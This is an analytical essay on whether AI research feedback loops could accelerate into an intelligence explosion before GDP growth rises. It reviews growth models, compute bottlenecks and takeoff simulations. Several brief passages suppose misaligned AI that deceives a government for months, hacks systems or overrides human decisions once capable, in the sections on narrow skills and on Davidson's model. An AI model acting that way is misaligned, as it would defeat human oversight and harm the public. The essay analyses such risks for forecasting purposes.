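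More research effort shortens that time. A developer that does ten times as much research per year uses up the easy ideas ten times as fast, so $d$ is ten times as large. With $\mathcal{R}$ still at 2, the gain doubles in about eleven months. However much research the developer does, the doubling time never falls below six months. When $d$ is very large, $m$ is negligible beside it, so the equation reduces to $\mathcal{R}e^{-m\tau} = 1$ and $m$ is $\ln \mathcal{R}/\tau$. With a reproduction number of 2, the gain then doubles once per cycle. It can double faster than that only if the cycle is shorter or the reproduction number is higher.

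In Burtsev's simplest model, extra money, chips and staff raise the speed of progress without changing the reproduction number. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether AI has passed the threshold. Finding out would require measuring how much each generation of AI adds to the productivity of the research behind the next one. People who wait for benchmark scores to accelerate may not get a warning until long after the loop has become self-amplifying.

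Measurements at one company could also understate the industry's reproduction number. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to an improvement 0.7 times as large in that company's next cycle and one 0.4 times as large at the other company, which copies it or hires the people who made it. Each company would measure only 0.7 in its own loop, below the threshold of 1, but the industry's reproduction number would be 1.1.

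Burtsev expects any such phase to end within a given research approach, because progress gets harder without limit as the approach nears its ceiling. A new architecture could raise the ceiling and start another phase. He illustrates this with simulations, but nobody has measured their most important parameters, so he chose values that display different kinds of behaviour. The mathematics shows that an unnoticed crossing is possible, but doesn't establish whether one has happened.

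### How short can a cycle get?

In some models of self-improving AI, capability reaches infinity by a definite date. In the usual equation, the rate of improvement is proportional to capability raised to some power, and capability reaches infinity if that power is above 1. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real AI improves in steps, because someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next.

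If every cycle takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of cycles fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite, even if each cycle improves AI far more than the one before. Capability can become infinite in finite time only if the cycles shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on shrink too slowly, since their sum has no limit, but cycles of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on shrink quickly enough, since they add up to 4 years. The improvements can then be small, as long as their sum has no upper limit.

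The earlier example, in which each cycle was 20% shorter than the last, also passes this test, since an endless series of systems took only 30 months. But suppose that no cycle can take less than a month. The first nine cycles take 26 months, with the ninth lasting about one month, and after that one new system appears each month. By month 30 there are 13 new systems in total instead of infinitely many, which would still be more than enough for a sonic boom if the fifth or eighth system was the dangerous one.

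Ord thinks such a floor is likely. Developers can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but they would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same. Pretraining, the first phase in which a model acquires most of its abilities, takes months, and new chipmaking equipment can take decades. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while cycles were getting shorter, settle into a much faster exponential once they reached the floor, and finally level off.

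Ord's analysis also limits what we can conclude from the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate an elasticity at one moment, but whether growth becomes explosive depends on the whole future course of the loop. An elasticity above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is some evidence against, but later changes could produce the opposite outcome in either case. Ord suggests that governments might require developers to report their cycle times. He adds that growth could be dangerous without becoming infinite, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of ordinary AI progress into each year.

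### Returns when AI does all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a case in which AI does all AI research, the stock of computer hardware no longer grows, and only software improves. If software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research effort. The condition for progress to keep accelerating then simplifies to $r > 1$, where $r$ is the return to research.

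Eth and Davidson define $r$ as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If $r$ is 2, software doubles twice when cumulative effort doubles, so four times as many AI researchers are at work. The next doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the last, but the larger workforce finishes it in half the time. If $r$ is 0.5, the workforce grows by only 41% and the next doubling takes 41% longer. If $r$ is exactly 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before.

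To estimate $r$, they compare the pace of software progress with the growth of research effort in several fields. The training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because hardware got cheaper. They settle on 6 months for both. For algorithms in general, efficiency on large problems typically grew by 28% a year while the number of programmers in the United States grew by about 7%, which suggests an $r$ of 4. They advise particular caution about this last figure.

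Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, including an allowance for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, because growing computing power has in the past let researchers run more experiments and look for methods that work only at a new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ideas. The threshold is in the middle of the lower range, so the estimate doesn't show whether progress would accelerate, although Forethought considers an explosion at least fairly likely. Forethought's later report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

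Long training runs are another obstacle. Eth and Davidson think these runs would delay an explosion without preventing it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. If training became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could take a third of the time and still train a system with ten times the effective compute. They suggest that run times could eventually approach zero, which Ord doubts. A few reductions in run time would be enough for the sonic boom.

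### The dispute over experimental compute

More AI researchers may not help much if they have to wait for computers to finish their experiments. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate how much difference this makes. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. They guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. With those weights, they estimate that the return to research is just below 1.

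That figure applies if staff and compute grow together. If AI multiplies the researchers while compute stays fixed, a standard production formula gives the extra labour a weight of only one third, and the effective return falls to about 0.3. The same correction lowers the estimates based on counts of published papers to below 1, though most had been above it. The inputs leave out academic research, which also benefits OpenAI. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise the estimated return.

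The standard formula assumes that extra labour always helps at least a little. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour can replace compute. In the paper's baseline model, it can do so fairly easily. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the best AI systems, labour and compute are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. The answer therefore depends on whether a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a leading model.

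Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines how much compute would limit the acceleration of software progress if labour and compute are complements. The parameter $\rho$ measures how easily one input can replace the other, and is negative for complements. If both inputs have equal weight, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could raise the pace of software progress to at most $2^{-1/\rho}$ times its present level. That ceiling is 32 times if $\rho$ is −0.2, 4 times if it is −0.5, and 2 times if it is −1. So a bottleneck could rule out runaway growth and still allow about two and a half years of progress in a month, or it could leave almost no room for acceleration.

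The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a developer can train the same test model with half the compute, it can run twice as many tests on the same computers. AI researchers could also catch errors before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early, and work on methods that need little compute. The table compares the possibilities for a developer whose AI does all the research and whose computing power is fixed. The weights in the middle rows come from Ho and Whitfill.

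| Role of experiments | Extra research effort from 1% more efficiency | Return needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is the only input | 1% | Above 1 |
| Two thirds of the weight, with a fixed number of experiments | 0.33% | Above 3 |
| Two thirds of the weight, but experiments get cheaper as efficiency rises | 1% | Above 1 |
| Indispensable at close to full scale, with a fixed number of experiments | Close to 0 once labour is abundant | No return is high enough |

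The dispute is therefore mostly about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This is some evidence that they can, but predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out whether a new method will work there at all. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite estimates that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Researchers who tested ideas only on small models would presumably miss many of the best ones. These estimates make the last row of the table harder to dismiss, though they don't show that full-scale experiments are necessary.

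Ho and Whitfill think existing data can't advance the argument much further. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also propose testing how well methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. Only a few companies can afford the second kind of test, because it requires training runs at the largest scale.

### Human work and lost gains

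People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* derives a ceiling on research capacity for the case in which AI can do a share $\alpha$ of research tasks and $L$ human researchers do the rest. Even with unlimited compute, capacity cannot exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-s)}},$$

where $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If AI can do 90% of tasks and $s$ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times what the same people could do alone. If $s$ is close to 0, it is 10 times, as in Amdahl's law. Either would be an enormous speed-up, but progress can't keep accelerating at a fixed $\alpha$. It has to come from AI taking over more of the remaining tasks.

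Some of the gain can also disappear between one system and the next. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, predicts in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that AI will become far better than people at completing a coding task or finding a bug, but that the software systems it works in will still face largely the same constraints. This friction makes the loop lossy. Suppose a change proposed by AI has to get through code review, a small experiment, a large experiment and integration into the next training run. If each stage preserves 80% of the potential gain, only 41% survives. A loop with a reproduction number of 2 before losses would then have one of 0.82, and its gains would die out.

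Lambert's point is strongest against forecasts that apply a gain on one task, such as writing code, to all of research. It is weaker as a prediction that the loop will stay below the threshold, because AI might also get better at reviewing code and choosing experiments. In the same example, raising the share that each stage preserves from 80% to 85% would bring the reproduction number to 1.04. Outsiders can't yet tell whether developers are above or below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish, among other figures, the share of technical advances that AI produces.

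## Whether economic output must rise too

Kokotajlo's scenario requires the research loop to keep accelerating while GDP stays near its usual path. Whether both can happen at once depends largely on which skills the loop needs and who pays for its computers.

### Skills that feed back and skills that don't

Cunningham and colleagues divide AI capability into two parts. Narrow capabilities, $C_1$, help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, $C_2$, raise output across the economy. Better algorithms can improve both, but only the narrow capabilities feed back into the research. The threshold condition from the previous section therefore keeps its form, with $C_1$ in place of $C$. It doesn't include $C_2$, so the feedback loop would run just as fast even if AI were useless in the rest of the economy.

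Whether broad capabilities accelerate as well depends on how much of each algorithmic gain passes through to them. If the pass-through stays constant, the two accelerate together. If it changes as algorithms improve, the condition for broad capabilities has an extra term:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A} > 1.$$

In an earlier example, the first two terms added up to 1.06, just enough for research to accelerate. Suppose every 1% gain in efficiency also reduces the pass-through by 0.1%. The sum for broad capabilities is then 0.96, so research speeds up while the growth of broad capabilities slows.

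The pass-through might shrink because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and improving an algorithm is often such a problem. AI may lack the data to learn other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. However, their best guess for the extra term is about zero when capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, since scores have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. This trend is only weak evidence about broad capabilities, because benchmarks tend to use tasks whose answers are easy to check.

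The division is also less sharp in practice than in the symbols. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to most tasks where a computer can quickly check the result, including software development, games and much of mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues imagine breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, alongside slow progress in messier fields. Some of this would raise GDP, though perhaps not by much.

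### Too narrow to do harm?

This division partly supports Kokotajlo's scenario, but it also weakens it. An AI whose skills are too narrow to raise output, such as one that can't manage a warehouse or a sales team, may also be unable to seize power or cause a catastrophe.

Hacking is the clearest exception. A computer can check whether a break-in on a test machine has worked, so an AI can practise with little human help. Hacking also draws on the same knowledge of code as AI research. Better hacking does little for GDP because attacks produce no economic output, though defenders can use it to find flaws in their software.

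Chip design and parts of military technology may be similar. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that automating research in these fields, as well as in AI and cyber operations, would add more to a country's power than automating labour in general, even if general automation added more to its growth. Competing governments would then have reason to automate these four fields first.

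Other dangerous skills are harder to separate from useful ones. Making a pathogen requires laboratory work, where experiments are slow and a computer can't check every result. Deceiving a government for months requires long-range planning and good judgement about people, which would also make an AI a capable manager or negotiator. Such an AI could raise output if firms used it widely. Firms may take years to do so, but the delay in GDP growth would then come from slow adoption rather than from the AI's skills being narrow.

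A narrow acceleration could also become a broad one. An AI trying to improve benchmark results might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while in use. Cunningham and colleagues mention such a discovery as a way for narrow progress to broaden quickly. The acceleration would not show up in GDP during the narrow phase, and the first broadly capable system would appear when development cycles were already short. This version fits the sonic boom well, but it depends on a discovery that may never happen.

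### Three loops and their factories

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could improve itself. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes mining the materials and building the factories.

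The last column of the table shows how far each loop could increase effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Factory work | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | None | About $10^{13}$ times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | Changes to existing factories | A further $10^{6}$ times |
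| Chip production | Years to build factories | New factories | A further $10^{5}$ times on Earth |

Only the software loop needs no factory work, because a developer can run better algorithms on the chips it already owns. A better chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chips. Production of a new design can begin within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that matching the existing stock of AI chips would take about a year, because Nvidia's revenue from these chips has doubled about every twelve months. Developers could have enough new chips for their largest training runs sooner if they gave those runs a larger share of the supply.

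The software loop will probably also be the first that AI can run by itself. AI companies can generate the data they need and observe their own researchers at work. Chip engineers do more varied work, often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, and mostly work for other companies. Automating chip production would need advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

Robots that build factories and mine metals produce output that counts toward GDP, so the chip production loop could hardly run at full scale without faster growth. Kokotajlo's order therefore requires the dangerous system to come from the software loop, perhaps with some help from better chips. Davidson and colleagues think the software loop has room for about four improvements as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That would be ample for a dangerous system, if such a distant extrapolation is anywhere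 near right.

They are less sure that software improvements alone can keep accelerating. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, they put the chance at about 50%, rising to 75% if AI also improves chip technology and 90% if it produces the chips too. So the feedback loops most likely to sustain an acceleration are also the ones most likely to involve the rest of the economy.

### The case for broad automation first

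Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect the economy to change long before AI takes over research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they begin with the modest contribution of research and development to past growth. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to private research, and for public research they use a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens of about another 0.2 points. Together, private and public research account for about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest from other causes such as better management and learning on the job.

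American firms and governments spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Automating ordinary work should therefore make more money than automating research. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI that automated all research and nothing else would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they think the same AI would be worth much more in other jobs.

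They make a separate argument about which uses of AI will come first, since the most valuable use of a technology need not be the earliest. They argue that research requires such a wide range of skills that AI able to do all of it could already do most other jobs. They judge that only six of the 14 tasks an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists require nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The rest involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning long studies. So people would see several waves of job losses before AI transformed science, and public opinion would change along with the labour market.

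AI research needs no tissue samples, so medical science is a poor guide to it. The comparison is fairer where AI researchers also have to manage long projects, coordinate with colleagues and use complicated software. Together with coding, those skills may be enough for most AI research, but they are not enough for nursing or building work.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automating AI research would speed it up for long, because experiments need computers. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment is about 0.7, so a 1% change in their relative cost changes the ratio in which firms use them by about 0.7%. In the previous section's formula for experimental compute, this corresponds to a $\rho$ of −0.43 and a maximum speed-up of about five times. That would still fit five years of ordinary progress into one, which would be more than enough for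 a sonic boom. However, the 0.7 estimate is for manufacturing, and Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

The post on the Effective Altruism Forum replies that AI research may be among the first remote jobs to be automated. If the earliest AI workers are expensive to run, companies will use them to replace their most highly paid staff. An AI that is occasionally brilliant but often fails can also be useful in research, though not in surgery. And AI companies understand their own work and keep detailed records of it, so they can train AI on it more easily than on anyone else's. The post still concludes that automated AI research will more likely than not matter most, but it gives some weight to Erdil and Barnett's greater expertise.

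These reasons make early automation of AI research plausible, but they don't show that it will come several years before AI is broadly used. Erdil and Barnett are probably right that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's scenario, because a system that contributes little to GDP can still help build a dangerous one.

### Who pays for the chips

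Economic growth could also accelerate first because AI research needs money. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for computing power that makes AI more capable still. If software improvements can't sustain an acceleration by themselves, this loop might make up the difference, and GDP might then have to rise along with AI.

The earlier calibration shows how much GDP would have to rise. It put the strength of the research loop at about 0.56, so the economic loop would have to supply the missing 0.44. Let $x$ be the proportional rise in output from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and suppose that investment in compute rises in proportion to output. Extra compute helps in two ways, since developers can use it for larger training runs and for more research. If computing makes up two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, and we leave out the benefits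 of extra data, the condition becomes approximately

$$0.56 + 6.5x + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 6.5x > 1.$$

This requires $x$ to be at least 0.04, meaning that output rises by at least 4% per point. Over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, AI would have had to raise GDP by about 90% in roughly 15 months. An acceleration that depended on GDP in this way would be obvious in the growth statistics.

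But Cunningham and colleagues point out that $Y$, the model's symbol for output, can stand for a single AI company's revenue as well as for GDP. Leading developers' revenue has typically tripled each year, so a 90% rise over the same period would be slow for them. The money can also come from investors, who fund most of these companies' spending because they expect future profits. An AI developer could therefore go through many rounds of the economic loop while world GDP hardly changed.

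The comparison is too favourable to the company because much of its revenue growth may come from customers who are only now adopting older models, or who have left a competitor, rather than from better AI. A single company can also buy more chips without much effect on their price, which would not be true if all the companies bought more at once. Money is also not the only constraint, as Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

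Investment can't grow faster than the economy for long either. Suppose AI companies spend 0.5% of world output on computers and data centres, and triple this spending every year (both figures are invented). After three years they would spend 13.5% of the original output. GDP includes new computers and buildings, so unless this spending displaced other output, it would add one percentage point to world growth in the first year, three in the second and nine in the third. At that pace, the economic loop could run for a year or two without an obvious rise in GDP growth. After that, either growth would accelerate or the money would begin to run out.

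### Feedback across several sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), presents a more general model. It combines a technological loop, in which many kinds of research can help one another, with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

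The test uses a table showing how strongly each stock, such as software or computing power, raises the amount added to every stock per unit of time. Suppose all the stocks increase by small percentages, in the proportions that the loops would maintain. The amount added to each stock per unit of time then rises by a multiple of that stock's own percentage increase, and this multiple is the same for every stock. It is the table's dominant eigenvalue, and growth is explosive if it exceeds 1.

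For example, suppose 1% better software raises the flow of software improvements by 0.9% and, through higher revenue, the flow of new chips by 0.2%, while 1% more chips raises those flows by 0.4% and 0.6%. Neither software nor chips can accelerate alone, because 0.9 and 0.6 are both below 1. But the matrix of all four effects has a dominant eigenvalue of 1.07, so together both accelerate. If better software brought in less money and raised the flow of new chips by only 0.05%, the eigenvalue would be 0.96 and neither would accelerate.

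In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, the point where the equations give infinite values. Real systems can't reach that point if every development cycle takes some minimum time, as Ord argues, but the equations may still describe their approach to it for a while. Bottlenecks don't change the result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

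If AI works at no cost, as assumed earlier, automating 5% of ordinary tasks would raise output once, by about 5%, which is less than two years of normal growth. A research explosion might therefore begin before much of the wider economy is automated.

However, if a singularity were six years away, GDP growth could still rise noticeably before then. On the simplest curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left. If output followed such a curve from an initial growth rate of 3%, growth would be 6% after three years, 9% after four and 18% after five. The acceleration would be clear about two years before the singularity.

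Even on this curve, the point of no return could come before growth had clearly accelerated. In the worked example with five further systems, it came after 23 months. If the example and the growth curve started at the same time, growth would then be about 4.4%, which a statistician could easily mistake for an ordinary good year. Output would probably rise even later if software improved first and other sectors followed slowly, though it would then have to rise more steeply at the end.

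### Why output follows its slowest sectors

GDP may also respond weakly to enormous improvements in a good because GDP growth weights each good by its share of spending. A good that becomes very cheap usually takes up a smaller share, so further improvements in it add less to growth.

A simple example is an economy with two goods, each of which accounts for half of all spending. AI makes the first good 1,000 times cheaper and leaves the price of the second unchanged. A basket that used to cost $100 now costs $50.05, with 5 cents going to the first good and $50 to the second. The same money buys almost exactly twice as many baskets, so real output has doubled. If the first good had become 10,000 times cheaper, output would still only have doubled.

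This calculation uses what the Brookings Institution (2018) calls a Laspeyres index, which measures the price of a fixed basket. A geometric mean index multiplies the relative price changes and, for two goods of equal weight, takes the square root. By this measure, prices fall by a factor of about 32 and output rises by the same factor. The fixed basket suits goods that people need in fixed proportions, such as a building's design and its bricks. The geometric mean suits goods on which people keep spending the same share of their money, so they buy far more of whatever gets cheap. The table shows how many times larger real output becomes, with the geometric mean weighted by each good's share of spending.

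| Fall in price | Half of spending, fixed basket | Half of spending, geometric mean | 2% of spending, fixed basket | 2% of spending, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 100 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* applies this reasoning to electronics. At recent prices, all the world's transistors in 1960 would be worth almost nothing, because a single modern chip contains so many. The essay concludes that real GDP growth "mostly tracks production of goods which aren't revolutionized", and that we can learn almost nothing from a smooth GDP curve about revolutions in other goods.

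That conclusion is too strong for current US statistics. Until 1996, the statisticians who calculate US GDP valued every year's output at one fixed set of prices. Now they calculate each year's growth using prices from around that year, then link the growth rates together. An improvement in a good therefore counts heavily while the good is still expensive, and loses weight only as the good gets cheaper.

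Kokotajlo's scenario depends heavily on when growth occurs. Suppose AI halves the price of the first good every year for ten years, making it about 1,000 times cheaper, and people buy the two goods in fixed proportions. Output grows by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second and 11% in the third, but by only 0.1% in the tenth. If AI transforms half of the economy, the first improvements cause one of the largest booms in history, and slow sectors keep the later ones from adding much to GDP. For GDP growth to stay low from the start, AI must transform only a small part of what people buy, as in the 2% columns, or firms must be slow to use it.

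## Simulations and expert forecasts

Growth theory gives conditions under which AI research keeps accelerating while output lags behind, but not how many months or years this takes. Forecasters have tried to estimate those times using simulations and personal judgement. Kokotajlo's scenario depends on how long it takes to get from AI that can automate research to far stronger AI, and how long it takes for growth to accelerate once AI could raise it. Most of the modelling covers the rise in AI capability, and much less covers the economy's response.

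### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) describes a simulation he developed for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The simulation starts from a guess at how much computation would be needed, using 2020 algorithms, to train AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Davidson's median guess was $10^{36}$ operations. In the simulation, better algorithms lower this requirement over time, and larger training runs get closer to it. Higher research spending speeds up progress in both algorithms and chips, and AI does part of the research before it can match professionals at every task.

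Davidson measured takeoff as the time from the first AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the first that could readily do all of them. An AI can readily do a task if using it would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. His best guess was that going from 20% to 100% requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. That would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold each year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold each year. He thought it would probably grow more than fivefold and might grow a hundredfold. In his simulations, AI's own contribution to research shortened the interval by a factor of about 2.5.

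After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Davidson gave a 25% chance that the interval would be under one year, 50% under three years and 80% under ten, assuming such AI arrives by 2100. When he counted only tasks in AI research, the chance of less than three years fell to 30%. By the time AI can do 20% of the whole economy's cognitive work, it can probably do more than 20% of AI research, so progress is already fast when the economy-wide interval begins.

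The factor of 10,000 is the most important assumption, and there is little evidence for it. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and tripling the size of an AI model, with data to match, takes only about ten times the training compute, so the factor could be small. On the other hand, machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, using methods that didn't bring them close to doing the rest. If AI automates the first 20% of today's cognitive tasks in a similar way, the remaining 80% could take decades.

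Reorganising businesses around AI could also affect the interval. Firms usually need years or decades to rearrange work so that a machine can do part of a job. If AI goes from being able to do 20% of the work to 100% in a few years, they won't have time. AI that could do a fifth of the work with enough reorganisation may then do much less until it can replace whole workers. Davidson relates this point to an argument for fast takeoff also called "sonic boom". The point makes Kokotajlo's version more plausible, because growth would respond slowly when AI was improving fastest.

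Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the rise in what AI can do, from impact takeoff, the rise in what it changes. He expected capabilities takeoff to take around three years. If AI is aligned, he expected its use to take about ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably, workers would resist being replaced, and people would be reluctant to hand over decisions. He wasn't confident in this forecast, partly because developers might keep their best systems for research until they were superhuman and then deploy them suddenly.

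Even this spread of automation might not raise growth to Kokotajlo's threshold of 9%. In Davidson's accounting, labour earns about half of a world output of $100 trillion. Going from 20% to 95% of tasks automated in ten years means automating 7.5% of tasks a year. Those tasks account for $3.75 trillion in wages, so automating them would add just under four percentage points to growth and bring it to about 7%. This counts only the wages that AI replaces, and new inventions or far more work at a lower price would raise the figure.

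Davidson expected the impact of unaligned AI to grow faster than its capability, because human decisions would hold the AI back only until it could override them.

### After AI takes over the research

The simulation in Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 report for Forethought starts when AI can already do all AI research. A developer replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that are as capable as the researcher and think 30 times as fast. The developer's stock of computers stays the same, and people never pause the work to check what the AI is doing. The simulation then goes through four steps.

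1. Software progress jumps to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. The jump is much smaller than the increase in labour because of limited experimental compute and duplicated work.
2. Better software provides more AI labour in proportion, and this labour improves the software further.
3. Each doubling of software takes $2^{p(1/r-1)}$ times as long as the one before. Here $r$ is the return to research, as before, and $p$ measures how much extra parallel labour helps. Doublings get faster if $r$ is above 1. Davidson and Houlden put $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
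4. As software approaches its physical limits, $r$ falls to zero. They put those limits between 6 and 16 factors of ten away, which is equivalent to 6–16 years of recent AI progress.

Repeated runs of the simulation, with inputs drawn from these ranges, gave the probability of about 60% reported earlier for three years of AI progress within one year, and about 40% for the same progress within four months. The probability of at least ten years of progress was about 20% within one year and about 10% within four months.

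The 60% figure depends less on self-sustaining acceleration than one might expect. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. So if computing power stayed fixed and software improved eight times as fast as before, each year would bring four years of total progress at the old pace. Three years of progress would take nine months, even if the pace never rose after the initial jump. A twofold jump, the bottom of the range, would only offset the lack of growth in computing power.

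At the same constant pace, ten years of progress would take 30 months, so acceleration matters here. Suppose $p$ is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration. With a return of 1.2, each doubling is 3.4% shorter than the last, and ten years of progress takes 18 months if we ignore the limits. With a return of 3.6, each doubling is 14% shorter, and the same progress takes between six and seven months. Ten years of progress also requires the limits to be at least ten factors of ten away. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

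A guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt illustrates what six years of progress could mean. A developer that began with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, might end with 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed. The simulation does not include GDP, and it relies on the standard production formula, which people who expect compute bottlenecks reject.

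### The AI Futures Model

Another simulation, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), comes from Kokotajlo's own team, the AI Futures Project, so its results aren't independent support for a scenario he wrote. It follows AI through a series of milestones: an automated coder, which can do all the coding at a leading developer; a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all the research, including choosing what to investigate; and superintelligence, which outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, by twice the margin between the best humans and the median professional.

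The model gives special weight to research taste, which is the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI writes all the code, the number of experiments is limited mainly by computing power, so better coding helps less and less. Better taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment.

With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's overall estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out automated chip design, chip production and automation of the wider economy. The model also leaves out GDP. But if automating the wider economy helps AI reach superintelligence within three years, GDP growth may already be rising by the time it arrives.

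The most important input for the interval from automated coder to superintelligence is how quickly taste improves as AI gets more capable. In Lifland's median case, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, each doubling would take less time than the last. In a 2026 comparison by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's inputs gave an interval of one year. Replacing only his estimate of how quickly taste improves (3.0) with Lifland's (2.1) lengthened it to 1.75 years.

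The latest version, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), allows time for training new models before better algorithms can help with further research. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, as Ord's argument about minimum cycle times would suggest. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 25% chance that obstacles missing from the model would make any takeoff last at least six months. All three now forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible, so a government-ordered slowdown would not count against their forecasts.

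The start date of the interval has also been disputed. Earlier versions relied on METR's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that one poorly known input, which controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model does not estimate what follows automation.

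The AI Futures Project now also uses AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers in its forecasts. The simple version of the speed-up method assumes that the excess over normal speed (the speed-up factor minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. It would take 13 months if the current speed-up is fourfold, as an internal survey at Anthropic found, and 44 months if it is only 1.04-fold, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound.

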